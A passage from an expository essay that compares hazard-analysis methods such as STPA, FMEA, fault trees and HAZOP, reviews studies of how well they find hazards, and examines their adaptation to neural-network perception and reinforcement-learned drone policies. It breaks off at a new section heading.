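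The term "recall" is misleading here because it normally means the share of everything there is to find, but Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided by everything the groups reported. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, so either a requirement that two groups found was counted twice, or no two groups found the same one. If all three methods had produced the same list, each would have scored 33%, whether that list was complete or contained only a tenth of the requirements. The scores therefore show which method gave the longest list, but not how many requirements all three missed, or whether STPA's list included everything on the others.

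The figures for types of requirement are a better test of the claim. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types, such as those about missing input or wrong output. They defined a method's coverage as the share of types it addressed, out of all the types addressed by at least one method. The STPA reports missed three in ten of these types. Part of the classification came from a book by Leveson, so it probably did not put STPA at a disadvantage.

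STPA also took the longest. Per hour, the groups using it reported about 23% of the requirements, compared with 21% for FMEA and 16% for FTA, so most of STPA's lead over FMEA came from working longer. The extra time may still count in STPA's favour if people using it have useful questions left to work on after an FMEA team has run out. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours and might have found more with extra time.

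These averages come from only three group reports per method, and the students had little experience of safety analysis. We can't tell from these averages how STPA would compare with FMEA when used by someone with 20 years of FMEA experience.

Sulaman and colleagues' study is closer to that situation. The system they analysed, like the car that brakes for pedestrians, uses a radar and a camera to detect obstacles, warns the driver, and brakes if necessary. One researcher had analysed it with STPA for an earlier paper. A colleague with long industrial experience then applied FMEA to the same documents without seeing the STPA results. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, in roughly the same time. Together they found 30 distinct hazards, eight of which only FMEA found.

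The paper is inconsistent about the rest. Its diagram shows 13 hazards in common and nine found only by STPA, but its matching table shows 11 of each. The counts differ because two STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards, so 11 STPA entries correspond to 13 FMEA entries. The percentages elsewhere in the paper fit the table.

The hazards that only FMEA found include a failure to switch between manual and automatic braking, poor communication performance, and an attacker impersonating a measuring device. Those that only STPA found include unnecessary braking, which could cause a rear-end crash. Two of the STPA-only hazards concerned interactions between components, which STPA's developers emphasise, while none of the FMEA-only hazards did.

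However, some of these differences may only be in wording. The FMEA list has a row for an "erroneous radar and camera", and the STPA list has a hazard in which the system malfunctions because of incorrect input from object detection. The researchers counted these as two hazards, each found by only one method, but someone else could reasonably have counted them as one.

### Estimating what both methods missed

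Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go, and catching a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish. This is called capture-recapture, and it also works for hazards if we treat each method as a catch:

*N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m*

Here *N* is the total number of hazards, *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers each method found, and *m* is the number that both found. Sulaman and colleagues did not make this calculation, but the figures in their diagram give 22 × 21 / 13, or about 36 hazards. Since the two analysts found 30 between them, about six would be missing from both lists. The matching table has only 19 FMEA hazards and an overlap of 11, which gives an estimate of 22 × 19 / 11 = 38. Using the diagram's figures but counting the two radar and camera entries as a match gives 33.

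A more serious problem is that the formula assumes independence, meaning that a hazard STPA finds is no more likely than any other to turn up in the FMEA. This assumption fails in practice because some hazards are obvious to everyone and others to almost no one.

Suppose a system has 25 easy hazards and 50 hard ones, and each method finds 80% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones. Each method then finds 22 hazards, about 16 of them in common, and the formula gives a total of 30 instead of the true 75. Engineers make the same mistake when they rely on assumption C, that the camera and the radar miss pedestrians independently.

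The estimate can also be too high, because two methods that concentrate on different kinds of hazard will have little overlap in what they find. Sulaman and colleagues did conclude that the methods complemented each other. So it is reasonable to believe that both analyses missed something, but not to put much trust in the figure of six.

To keep the system simple, the researchers treated the radar, the camera and the motion sensors as a single "object detection system". Neither analyst could then ask whether the sensors miss things independently, so both were bound to miss assumption C.

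Neither analysis includes hazards involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system may not involve much human input, but it warns the driver and lets the driver take over. The STPA table lists a missing warning as negligible because the automatic brakes will prevent the collision if everything else works. Applying STPA more strictly, without relying on safeguards, might have led the analysts to pay more attention to the driver.

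### Testing the methods on a known accident

Neither study had a set of known correct answers to compare its results with. A stronger test would use a system with a fault that the experimenters know about and the analysts don't. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body for the power industry, may have done this in part of a comparison of six methods.

The EPRI team described its work at a public meeting, transcribed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013). The team applied six methods separately to two examples from real events at power plants: functional FMEA, design FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP, STPA and a newer method called purpose graph analysis. One example was a digital controller for a steam turbine that drives a pump to inject cooling water into a reactor at high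 pressure.

In the slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, John Thomas, who was a member of the team, lists the coolant injection case as a "blind study to test multiple methods" and asks which of them can identify the accident. The slides don't give the answer. Bruce Geddes, an engineer on the team, told the committee that the examples came from operating records the team had already researched. Some members therefore knew what had gone wrong.

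The test could still have been blind if those members kept the details from the people who applied the methods. A reader would need to know who had the details and what each method found before counting the test as evidence for STPA. Leveson and Thomas don't identify the cases in which only STPA found the cause of an accident, so it isn't clear whether this was one of them.

Ray Torok, EPRI's project manager, warned that the team's comparison of the methods' strengths was "somewhat qualitative" and that its members didn't always agree about it. The team judged that FMEA and fault trees concentrate on failures, while HAZOP and STPA also cover unintended behaviour in equipment that hasn't failed. Design FMEA, which starts from individual parts, was the usual choice for digital upgrades at nuclear plants, but the team thought it was weak at finding hazards other than failures.

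Committee members disagreed about whether such FMEAs are worth the effort. Dennis Bley said that he had read many of them for systems with many backups and had yet to see anything especially useful. Myron Hecht, the committee's consultant, replied that an FMEA without surprises is reassuring because it shows that the safeguards cover the failures of individual parts. This is a fair defence of FMEA as a check on known failures, but it gives no reassurance about failures the analysis doesn't list.

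Another member, John Stetkar, described how the analysis itself can produce undocumented assumptions. When engineers study the effects of fire on a plant, they often start from its existing fault trees. Some of these trees omit failures that a fire could cause, such as an open valve closing by itself. Stetkar had found analysts who left out failure modes because they assumed, without checking, that they were unimportant. The failure modes mattered when someone put them back in. He said of these choices that "sometimes they're not written decisions". This is one person's experience, but it is a good reason not to treat an old fault tree as complete.

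### How much depends on the analyst

In Sulaman and colleagues' study, only one analyst used each method, so readers can't tell whether differences in the results came from the methods or the analysts. Researchers can separate the two effects by having several people use the same method, or by having the same people use it twice.

In one such test, participants used STPA and two other methods that look at whole systems, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS, on two occasions. The researchers measured reliability (how stable each person's results were) and validity (how well the results matched a reference analysis). STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them. An analyst who repeats an STPA may therefore produce a noticeably different list of risks. Some of the differences between the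 STPA and FMEA lists for the collision avoidance system could also come from this variation rather than from the methods themselves.

In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode studied Net-HARMS in more detail. The method covers risks within individual tasks and risks that emerge across a whole system of work. The researchers compared participants' results with an expert analysis that two of them had written. Individual participants performed poorly, but their combined results were significantly better.

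Pooling analysts' findings can uncover many more hazards than one analyst would find alone. If five analysts each independently find 30% of the hazards, together they will find 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But colleagues who share a background tend to miss the same hazards, so five engineers from the same team would probably find fewer.

Dallat and colleagues also re-examined the "false alarms", the risks that participants had listed but the experts had not. Experts who reviewed them concluded that they might be credible risks. This complicates the measurement, because if the experts' list was incomplete, some of the participants' apparent mistakes were correct. No one knows how many risks were missing from both lists.

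### What engineers think of the methods

Some comparisons measure whether people find a method suitable, which is easier to measure than whether it works. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022) considered the four methods for an automatic emergency braking system that detects objects, warns the driver, and brakes partly or fully. FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, examines how ordinary variations in different functions can combine to cause trouble. The paper evaluated the methods with a model of why people accept and use new technology. This helps a company decide which method its engineers might adopt, but an easily adopted method may still miss conditions such as icy roads.

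Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, asked industry staff to try HAZID, FMECA, SAfER and STPA themselves. They held three one-day workshops in 2021, on self-driving haul trucks (nine industry participants), automated underground coal cutting (eight) and a remotely operated coal processing plant (nine). HAZID is a facilitated discussion of hazards and their causes. FMECA is FMEA with a ranking of how serious each failure is. SAfER considers the strategies people might use to make a decision, such as guessing, copying a colleague or following the written procedure.

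Participants rated the methods from 1 to 5. The table lists them in the order in which every workshop used them.

| Method | Ease of learning | Overall effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

The highest and lowest effectiveness scores differ by only about a quarter of a point, so we can conclude little from them. The surveys that should have followed the haul truck workshop are missing, so at most 17 people gave ratings afterwards. They rated how effective the methods seemed, and no one checked the results against a list of real hazards.

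The ratings for ease of learning fall steadily in the order the methods were scheduled. STPA may be the hardest to learn, and most participants already knew something like HAZID. But they also started STPA after 2 p.m., at the end of a day that had included three other methods. The fixed order could also have helped STPA, because by then the participants had spent hours discussing the same system. Each method had only 75 minutes, including the introduction, and no workshop completed a full SAfER analysis.

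Hassall and colleagues acknowledged that the workshops were short and that the volunteers may not have been typical. They concluded that no single method was enough for any of the three cases. They also reviewed 20 papers, selected from more than 600, and found the comparisons between older and newer methods "quite equivocal".

*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) also compares descriptions of the methods. It uses eight criteria to rate FMEA, functional hazard analysis, and a method that traces how failures spread between functions. It credits FMEA with ranking risks by severity and likelihood, and the tracing method with handling several failures at once. A table like this is useful for choosing a method, but it describes what the methods are designed to do rather than what analysts find with them.

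### Combining the methods

EPRI's team thought combining methods could reduce the work of analysis. A design FMEA of a digital system could run to 1,000 pages, much of it about failures that don't affect safety. Torok suggested first using a method that starts from the accident to find which parts matter, then examining only those parts in detail. He guessed that this might reduce the FMEA to 100 pages. Geddes added that a reasonable effort on each of two methods might take less work overall than taking one method as far as it can go.

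Later research for EPRI led to Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems (HAZCADS), a combination of STPA and fault tree analysis that Sandia National Laboratories developed. Williams and Clark (2019) describe it in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*. The analyst uses STPA to find unsafe control actions, then adds them to a fault tree as events. STPA is good at finding new ways for digital equipment to cause problems, and the fault tree shows which combinations of events lead to the accident.

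Williams and Clark added unsafe control actions to a fault tree for an invented system that supplies water to two steam generators in a nuclear plant. The accident they analyzed was the loss of both generators. The original tree had 36 minimal cut sets, all combinations of hardware failures. The expanded tree had 256, of which 36 contained only hardware failures, 120 combined hardware failures with unsafe control actions, and 100 contained only unsafe control actions.

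The number of cut sets is a poor measure of how many new hazards the analysts discovered, because it counts combinations of causes. The increase is exactly what we would get if six hardware failures could disable each generator and STPA added ten unsafe control actions for each. The number of pairs would then rise from 6 × 6 = 36 to 16 × 16 = 256, a sevenfold increase from fewer than three times as many causes. The additional causes may still be important.

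Williams and Clark also found that eight of the system's 18 digital components did not contribute to the accident, so the plant could concentrate its security spending on the other ten. This is sensible if the tree is complete, but a component that no one has linked to the accident looks the same in the tree as a harmless one.

For the braking car, STPA led to a case missing from the fault tree, in which the controller releases the brakes while the car is still sliding on ice. The fault tree led to the question of whether one cause could make both sensors miss a pedestrian, which STPA's scenario prompts don't cover directly. An analyst who used HAZCADS, which combines the two methods, would have both in one diagram.

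Hassall and colleagues propose a different combination of methods for mines. The team would diagram how people and machines interact, as in STPA, then identify failures with HAZID or a modified FMECA, and finally use a revised SAfER to consider how people might respond. This is a proposal for further research, so there are no results yet.

### Does STPA find everything the others find?

In Sulaman and colleagues' study, FMEA found eight hazards that STPA did not. This is the clearest evidence against Leveson and Thomas's claim in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that STPA found everything in "all of these evaluations". Some of the eight, such as an attacker who pretends to be a measuring device, would remain even if the two lists were matched more generously. The coverage figures from the Stuttgart experiment also count against the claim. Both studies came out before the handbook, but Leveson and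 Thomas may have meant only the evaluations presented at their workshops.

A more skilled analyst could well have found the eight hazards that the STPA analysis missed, since nothing in STPA prevents an analyst from considering a false sensor signal and asking who sent it. Likewise, an excellent FMEA analyst might have found the hazards that only STPA found. If we blame the analyst whenever a method misses something, no comparison can count against the method. A company needs to know what its own engineers will find with the time they have.

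The claim that STPA finds more has better support. STPA produced the longest lists in the Stuttgart experiment and in the reliability test. Sulaman and colleagues found that it gave more detailed causes for each hazard, although the number of hazards was almost the same. Teikari's conclusion, from a review of the methods for nuclear control systems, is more modest than Leveson and Thomas's and seems about right. Teikari concludes that STPA has found faults in some systems that the older methods missed.

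The evidence on how much time the methods take is mixed. The students needed more time for STPA than for either of the other methods, but Sulaman and colleagues estimated that STPA and FMEA took about the same time. Experienced teams may use the time better. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and identified defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, no one at Google carried out an FMEA of the same system for comparison. STPA can avoid work that a large FMEA would spend on harmless failures, so the difference in time between them probably depends on the size of the system.

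### From hazards to undocumented assumptions

These studies counted hazards, risks or requirements, not undocumented assumptions, so their counts may not show how well each method finds such assumptions. A brake fluid leak adds one item to a list of hazards, but any brake engineer already checks the matching assumption that the brakes don't leak. The umbrella problem also adds one item, and it could reveal that no one knows which pedestrians the detector can recognise. A method that produces a shorter list could therefore be better at finding the assumptions that matter.

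Most of the systems are also unlike the braking car. Train doors, anti-lock brakes and steam turbine controllers follow written rules. The collision avoidance and emergency braking systems have to recognise objects, but Sulaman and colleagues attributed most of their hazards to software defects, failed components and communication errors, not to gaps in training data. We don't know whether the methods would rank the same for a system whose main weakness is a neural network that works as trained.

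A more direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could take a detailed safety case for a system with a learned component, remove some of its written assumptions, and give the rest of the case to several teams, each using a different method. They could count how many of the removed assumptions each team recovered. This test would still miss assumptions that no one had thought of, but it would score every team against the same list.

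The table below uses the braking car's five assumptions instead. It is only an illustration, based on a reading of each method's prompts. Because no teams carried out the analyses and the example has only five assumptions, a column's total would not be a meaningful score.

| Assumption | STPA | FMEA | HAZOP | FTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: enough grip | Yes, as a disturbance from the environment | Only if stopping in time is a listed function | Yes, if the team applies "less" to deceleration | Only if the top event is a collision |
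| B: pedestrians resemble the training data | Partly, through the limits of the sensors | Partly, if a missed pedestrian counts as a failure | Partly, through "less" or "late" detection | No, the tree stops at the missed pedestrian |
| C: the sensors miss people independently | No direct prompt | No direct prompt | No direct prompt | Yes, at the AND gate |
| D: an attentive driver | Yes, as a human controller | Only if the team questions the driver as a safeguard | Yes, if the team applies "no" or "late" to the driver's braking | Yes, as an event in the tree |
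| E: detector and camera unchanged | Yes, as changes to sensors and software | Partly, through the camera mount | Partly, through "other than" | Only if the analyst adds it as a cause |

One reason to combine STPA and FTA is that together they have a direct prompt for every assumption except B, which is the assumption that comes most directly from learning from data.

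## Adapting hazard analysis to neural networks and learned policies

STPA, FMEA and HAZOP are all hard to apply to assumption B, that pedestrians resemble those in the training data, because each method needs a list of commands, parts, functions or flows to work through. The braking car's detector has only layers of numerical weights between the camera image and the report of a pedestrian, and no layer is dedicated to recognising umbrellas. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a set of Siemens slides by Zeller, describes the same difficulty in industry. Engineers specify a network by example and can't easily divide it into functional blocks that people understand.

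Learned policies are even harder to analyze. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and engineers can train a network to act as one through reinforcement learning. The network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights to increase a numerical reward based on the results. A conventional drone has separate software for perception, route planning and motor control, so an analyst can list what each part passes to the next. A learned policy may turn sensor readings directly into movements. Such a policy is a single box in an STPA diagram, with no separate output for a command such as "go around the tree".

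### Training as part of the control structure

One response is to analyse the people who build the network as well as the network itself. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveys 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components, and finds that only two of them model development as well as operation. It proposes a variant, DeepSTPA, which extends the control structure to the stages of development, including data collection, training and testing, and to the layers of the network.

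For the braking car, the analyst would add the data team to the diagram as a controller. The team's command is "add these images to the training set", its feedback is the miss rate on the test set, and its process model is what it believes about the pedestrians in the images. One unsafe control action would be failing to add images of people under large umbrellas when the car will drive in the rain.

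The analyst explains this by looking at the team's feedback. The test set has no large umbrellas either, so the miss rate gives the team no reason to change its mind. Negating the scenario gives a more useful version of assumption B: the test set would reveal any kind of pedestrian that the training set lacks. An analyst can find this assumption without thinking of umbrellas, by asking what feedback the team gets about people it has not photographed. Standard STPA includes this question only if the data team is in the diagram.

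In the DeepSTPA case study, the researchers analysed an automatic emergency braking system with both DeepSTPA and standard STPA. They compared the two methods using their own qualitative ratings, which are weaker evidence than the small experiments on STPA and FMEA.

*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a car that drives itself on motorways. Its diagram has five stages, from designing the training scenes to deployment. The unsafe control actions include leaving tunnel entrances, where the light changes sharply, out of the training scenes, and rewarding fast cruising at the expense of safe merging. A safety case could easily omit the matching assumptions, for example that the training objective gives merging enough weight.

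Kou and colleagues write that an STPA confined to operation would have missed most of these unsafe control actions. Of the 14 they list, 11 belong to stages before deployment, so this is true almost by definition. They didn't test whether an ordinary STPA would find the same problems when looking for causes. An analyst who asks why the car drifts out of its lane at a tunnel entrance could well trace this to the missing training scenes.

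Several entries also describe poor results rather than commands. One is "insufficient detection of small obstacles", which is a serious weakness in a network. Because it isn't a command, STPA's list of four ways a command can be unsafe doesn't help much in finding it.

The network in this example has separate modules for perception, navigation and planning, with defined connections between them. Kou and colleagues limit their method to such designs. If a network maps camera images to steering commands without separate modules, the analyst can still examine how engineers trained it, but must again treat the network itself as a single component.

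### Guide words for data and layers

Some of the DeepSTPA researchers had already tried something similar with HAZOP. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, divide a system into three levels and apply guide words to each. Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object-detection network to find its dock. These entries are typical:

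| Level | Deviation | Result | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No action | Erratic course | The camera briefly sends no data | Acoustic guidance as a second sensor |
| Building the network | Wrong label | Low accuracy | Someone mislabels an image | Check the labels |
| Inside the network | Imprecise extraction of visual features | Wrong output | Too few layers | Add layers |

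Qi and colleagues call problems at the two lower levels "latent hazards", because they can cause an accident only through the rest of the system. They also change the guide words. "Less", which in a chemical plant might mean too little water, now means too little data. They add words such as "incomplete", "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered) and "incapable" (for data that no one can label).

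The middle level is the most useful for finding undocumented assumptions. If the braking car's team applies the guide word "less" to data collection, it has to ask which pedestrians appear in too few images. The team still has to find the answer, but it can compare its test images with a catalogue of situations known to cause problems for computer vision. Earlier researchers compiled the catalogue with an adapted HAZOP, and *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) describes it.

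At the lowest level, hazard analysis produces results closer to general advice on designing networks. Salay and colleagues count a badly chosen network structure as a fault specific to machine learning, so analysts do have something to look for. But a finding such as "too few layers" doesn't identify which pedestrians the network will miss, and an operator can't check it against conditions on a street.

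The levels are also hard to connect. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for links where the same guide word appears at two levels. For example, "no localisation" might explain "no action". They acknowledge that this works only if the experts choose identical words. They also sketch a Bayesian network to link causes across levels, but its probabilities are illustrative, and they leave its practical use as an open problem.

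They allow a team to skip the lowest level once it has found and dealt with all the hazards at the levels above, but a team that has overlooked umbrellas will still believe it has met this condition.

### Errors in the "world model"

Analysts can also examine a network's output at the point where other software starts to rely on it, without analysing the network's internals. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, call this output the "world model", the system's record of what is around it. The software that decides how to drive has to treat the world model as true because it has nothing to check it against. If the world model is badly wrong, the car is in what they call a hazardous internal system state, and decision software that works perfectly can still cause a crash.

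The analysis starts after a team identifies the hazards for the whole vehicle. The team describes a driving scenario, including the type of road, the conditions and what should happen. It then applies ten guide words to each piece of information the decision software uses, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. For example, "no" means the system misses an object, "as well as" means it reports one that isn't there, and "reverse" could mean a pedestrian walking towards the car appears to be walking away. For each deviation, the team records the consequences on different kinds of road, the possible causes, and any new safety requirements.

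Molloy and McDermid illustrate the guide words with real errors. A Tesla identified the moon as an amber traffic light ("other than"), and a system for guiding aircraft on the ground detected joins in the concrete as well as the painted lines ("more").

The one added word, "intermittent", describes malfunctions in which a system identifies an object, loses it and finds it again. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 repeatedly changed its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movement. At one point it predicted that she would travel along the left-turn lanes instead of across the road.

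The tracking software relied on an object keeping the same classification long enough to show where it was going. A team that applied the guide word "intermittent" to the classification, and asked what the tracker would do, could have found this assumption without knowing why the network was unsure. But the accident isn't a fair test of the method, because Molloy and McDermid developed their guide words with such malfunctions in mind.

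The method is better at tracing the consequences of a wrong output than at finding when the network will produce one. Every row of the lane-keeping tables gives "incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a possible cause, without tracing what would cause the misinterpretation. For the braking car, that phrase would cover everything in assumption B. For a pedestrian detector, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) uses a table like an FMEA to trace each class of error to a weakness in the model, and then to the cause of that weakness. It also recommends working backwards from failures found in testing.

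The method also does not cover assumption C, that the sensors miss people independently of one another. Molloy and McDermid analyse each type of sensor separately and leave shared causes of failure to later research.

Their table for emergency braking swaps two effects, a mistake that matters for a car like the one in the example. It lists braking too early as the result of the radar overestimating the distance to an obstacle, and braking too late as the result of underestimating it. In fact, a car brakes later for an obstacle that seems farther away. The equivalent rows for cruise control are correct. A table with a row for every guide word can make an analysis look more carefully checked than it is.

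Molloy and McDermid expect some readers to object that competent designers would catch these problems anyway. They reply that such malfunctions have reached cars on the road. Their first trial of the method, on a small delivery robot in a university building, was still under way when they wrote.

Analysts can also apply guide words to units larger than a single piece of information. For their X-ray robot, Stefanakos and colleagues adapted SHARD, a version of HAZOP for software, and applied its guide words to a whole "robotic service", which may include sensing, deciding and moving. Molloy and McDermid had decided against SHARD for perception because it implicitly assumes simple data, such as single numbers, whereas camera images are much richer.

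### A guard around the network

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, keep the network as one box and analyse the safeguards around it. They applied STPA to a hypothetical flight test in which a network steers one aircraft into formation behind another that a human pilot is flying. A safety filter between the network and the controls chooses the command *u* that solves

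*minimise ‖u_desired − u‖² subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every i*

Here *u_desired* is the network's command, *x* is the state of the aircraft, and each *BCᵢ* is a constraint that keeps the aircraft out of states from which it could no longer avoid a hazard such as a collision. If the network's command satisfies every constraint, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies them all.

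With a filter like this, the safety claim depends much less on what the network learned and more on the filter having accurate positions for both aircraft and the leader flying predictably. Hobbs and colleagues list 16 such operating assumptions, including daylight, good visibility and no other traffic nearby. One is that the pilots or the ground crew will notice if conditions go outside these limits. This resembles assumption D, the attentive driver, but it is written down, so a reviewer can object to it. The list is part of the description of the planned test, which precedes the STPA, so it came from careful planning rather than from the STPA.

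A filter would not help the braking car avoid a pedestrian the network has missed, because the filter would need the network to supply the pedestrian's position. The approach is better suited to networks that choose movements than to networks that recognise objects.

### Replacing commands with mission phases

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to policies trained by reinforcement learning. (STPA-RL is a different method, which uses reinforcement learning to explore loss scenarios.) The paper's example is a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. The drone is modelled on the Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized research quadcopter, with a laser sensor, GPS and motion sensors added. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver the package within 0.5 metres of the target.

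As in standard STPA, the analysis begins with losses and hazards. The hazards are that the drone comes too close to an obstacle, does not reach its destination, or fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

A timeline then replaces the control structure. Senczyszyn and colleagues divided the mission into three phases: take-off and flight between points, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They trained the policy on the whole mission for 20 million time steps, so that it could learn behaviour that spans several phases, and then tested each phase separately.

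Within a phase, they treat "obstacle avoidance" as if it were a command and look for ways it could be unsafe. The drone may fail to avoid an obstacle, swerve when there is none, or react too late or too weakly. These failures describe the drone's flight, since the network never issues an "avoid" command.

Standard STPA would now reason about why the controller might go wrong. RL-STPA uses experiments instead. The framework includes a list of disturbances to vary in simulation:

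- noise of increasing strength in the sensors, delays of up to five frames, and obstructions that hide up to half the field of view
- noisy motors, or motors that respond up to five time steps late
- wind of up to 40 mph (18 m/s), fog and moving obstacles

The team looks for conditions that tend to accompany failures. It can then restrict where the system operates, or change the training and repeat the cycle.

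The published results cover wind and the arrangement of trees during obstacle avoidance. In each run, the drone started at a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach the same distance on the other side. The intervals in the last column are not in the paper and assume 20 runs at every wind speed, the number Senczyszyn and colleagues give for the conditions whose flight paths they show.

| Wind | Success rate | Runs | 95% interval |
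|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20 of 20 | 83–100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 20 of 20 | 83–100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 19 of 20 | 75–99.9% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 11 of 20 | 32–77% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 8 of 20 | 19–64% |

The success rate was 90% with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, which they specify as wind of up to 4.5 m/s and obstacles that don't vary in size.

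The wind limit documents a previously undocumented assumption. The claim that this drone avoids trees had always depended on light wind, but no one could have learned that from the network's weights. An analyst using ordinary STPA would probably have asked about wind, but wouldn't have produced a figure that an operator can compare with a weather report.

### How far to trust the wind limit

The evidence for 4.5 m/s is thin. At that speed the drone succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, which is compatible with a wide range of true success rates. The bottom of the 95% interval is the rate *p* at which 19 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

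*20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.025*

The lower limit is about 75.1%. The upper limit is the success rate at which 19 or fewer successes in 20 trials would occur only 2.5% of the time. Solving 1 − *p²⁰* = 0.025 gives about 99.9%. In a wind of 4.5 m/s, the drone might therefore fail as often as once in four attempts or as rarely as once in 800.

The runs show that strong wind is a problem. If wind made no difference, a gap as large as 19 successes versus 11 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But there are no results between 4.5 and 9 m/s, so the steep decline could begin anywhere in that range, and the drone had already failed once at the speed that became the limit. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate exceeds 99%, the team would need 299 runs without a failure. That should be feasible in a simulator, especially since the team has already trained the policy for 20 million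 time steps.

A more basic problem is that the success rate counts every run in which the drone got past the tree, even if it flew too close. In calm air with a single tree, all 20 runs counted as successes, although the drone violated the 0.25-metre minimum separation. Coming too close to an obstacle is the first hazard on the researchers' list, and in STPA a hazard matters even when no loss follows. A count of runs without a hazard would be lower even in calm air, and might not support any wind limit.

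Testing each phase separately also introduces assumptions. Each avoidance run starts from a set position, but on a real mission the drone reaches the tree with the speed and heading it had at the end of the previous phase. Senczyszyn and colleagues also derived the phases from successful missions, so a drone that is spinning after clipping a branch is in none of the three phases, even though failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre is one of the hazards.

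The experiment measured the effect of wind because wind was on the list of disturbances. The list is sensible, but if the laser sensor cannot detect thin wires and the simulated forest contains none, the tests will not reveal the problem. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to find every loss scenario, and that it finds correlations between conditions and failures rather than the reasons for the network's decisions.

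They also assume that the simulator is faithful. The 4.5 m/s limit applies to a simulated wind and a model of one very small drone, and a heavier drone would behave differently. To use the limit, an operator would also have to know the wind speed among the trees, which may differ from the forecast. The sensors listed for the drone don't include a wind gauge.

In response to the results, the team added a penalty for flying too close to obstacles and trained the policy for another 3 million time steps at each wind level. The paper leaves the results of this retraining to future work, so it contains no evidence that the cycle of testing and retraining makes the drone safer. The retrained policy would also need new tests, including some without wind, because training in strong wind could change how it flies in calm air.

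### Use beyond the original case studies

The case studies for DeepSTPA, UniSTPA, the hierarchical HAZOP and RL-STPA all come from the researchers who devised the methods. RL-STPA appears in more than one source, but these are not independent replications. The slides *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, 2025) present it as part of a wider testing process. The demonstration is again autonomous drone navigation, and the funding comes from the same US Army contract. The companion paper, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, applies similar disturbances to drone landing.

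The US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron applied standard STPA to an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed military aircraft, before agents trained by deep reinforcement learning flew it in July 2023. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the analysis. A test team can evidently use the method on an aircraft flown by a neural network. But this was one team's use, without a comparison group, so it doesn't show whether adding mission phases or a diagram of the training process would have uncovered anything more.

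RL-STPA could be tested independently without an aircraft. A second team could take the trained drone policy and the simulator, but not the original list of disturbances, and write its own list. If the new list omitted wind, that would help show how much the original result depended on who wrote the list.

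## Computing the conditions under which a safety claim holds

The RL-STPA researchers found a wind limit for their drone by flying it at five simulated wind speeds. Other methods compute such a condition from a model, many tests or records, so engineers don't have to guess it.

The ideal result is the weakest assumption, the least demanding condition under which a safety claim is true. Every situation that meets the condition is safe, and every situation that doesn't is unsafe. For the car that brakes for pedestrians, the total stopping distance must be at most 35 metres:

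*7.5 + 15² / (2 × 9.81 × μ) ≤ 35*

Solving for *μ* gives a minimum friction of about 0.42. Assumption A, that the road has enough grip, is now a specific value that a reviewer can dispute and a road engineer can measure. Requiring 0.7 would also make the claim true, but it would rule out a road with a friction of 0.5, where the car stops in time, after about 30 metres. A minimum of 0.3 would allow packed snow, where the car hits the pedestrian.

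The weakest assumption depends on which quantities can vary. If the car can slow down, the condition becomes a relation between speed and grip. On packed snow, the car can stop within 35 metres from speeds up to just under 13 m/s (about 47 km/h).

The stopping distance is simple enough to solve by hand, but a neural network with millions of weights is not, so the methods below either leave the network out of the calculation or estimate its behavior from samples.

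### Replacing the network with an unknown

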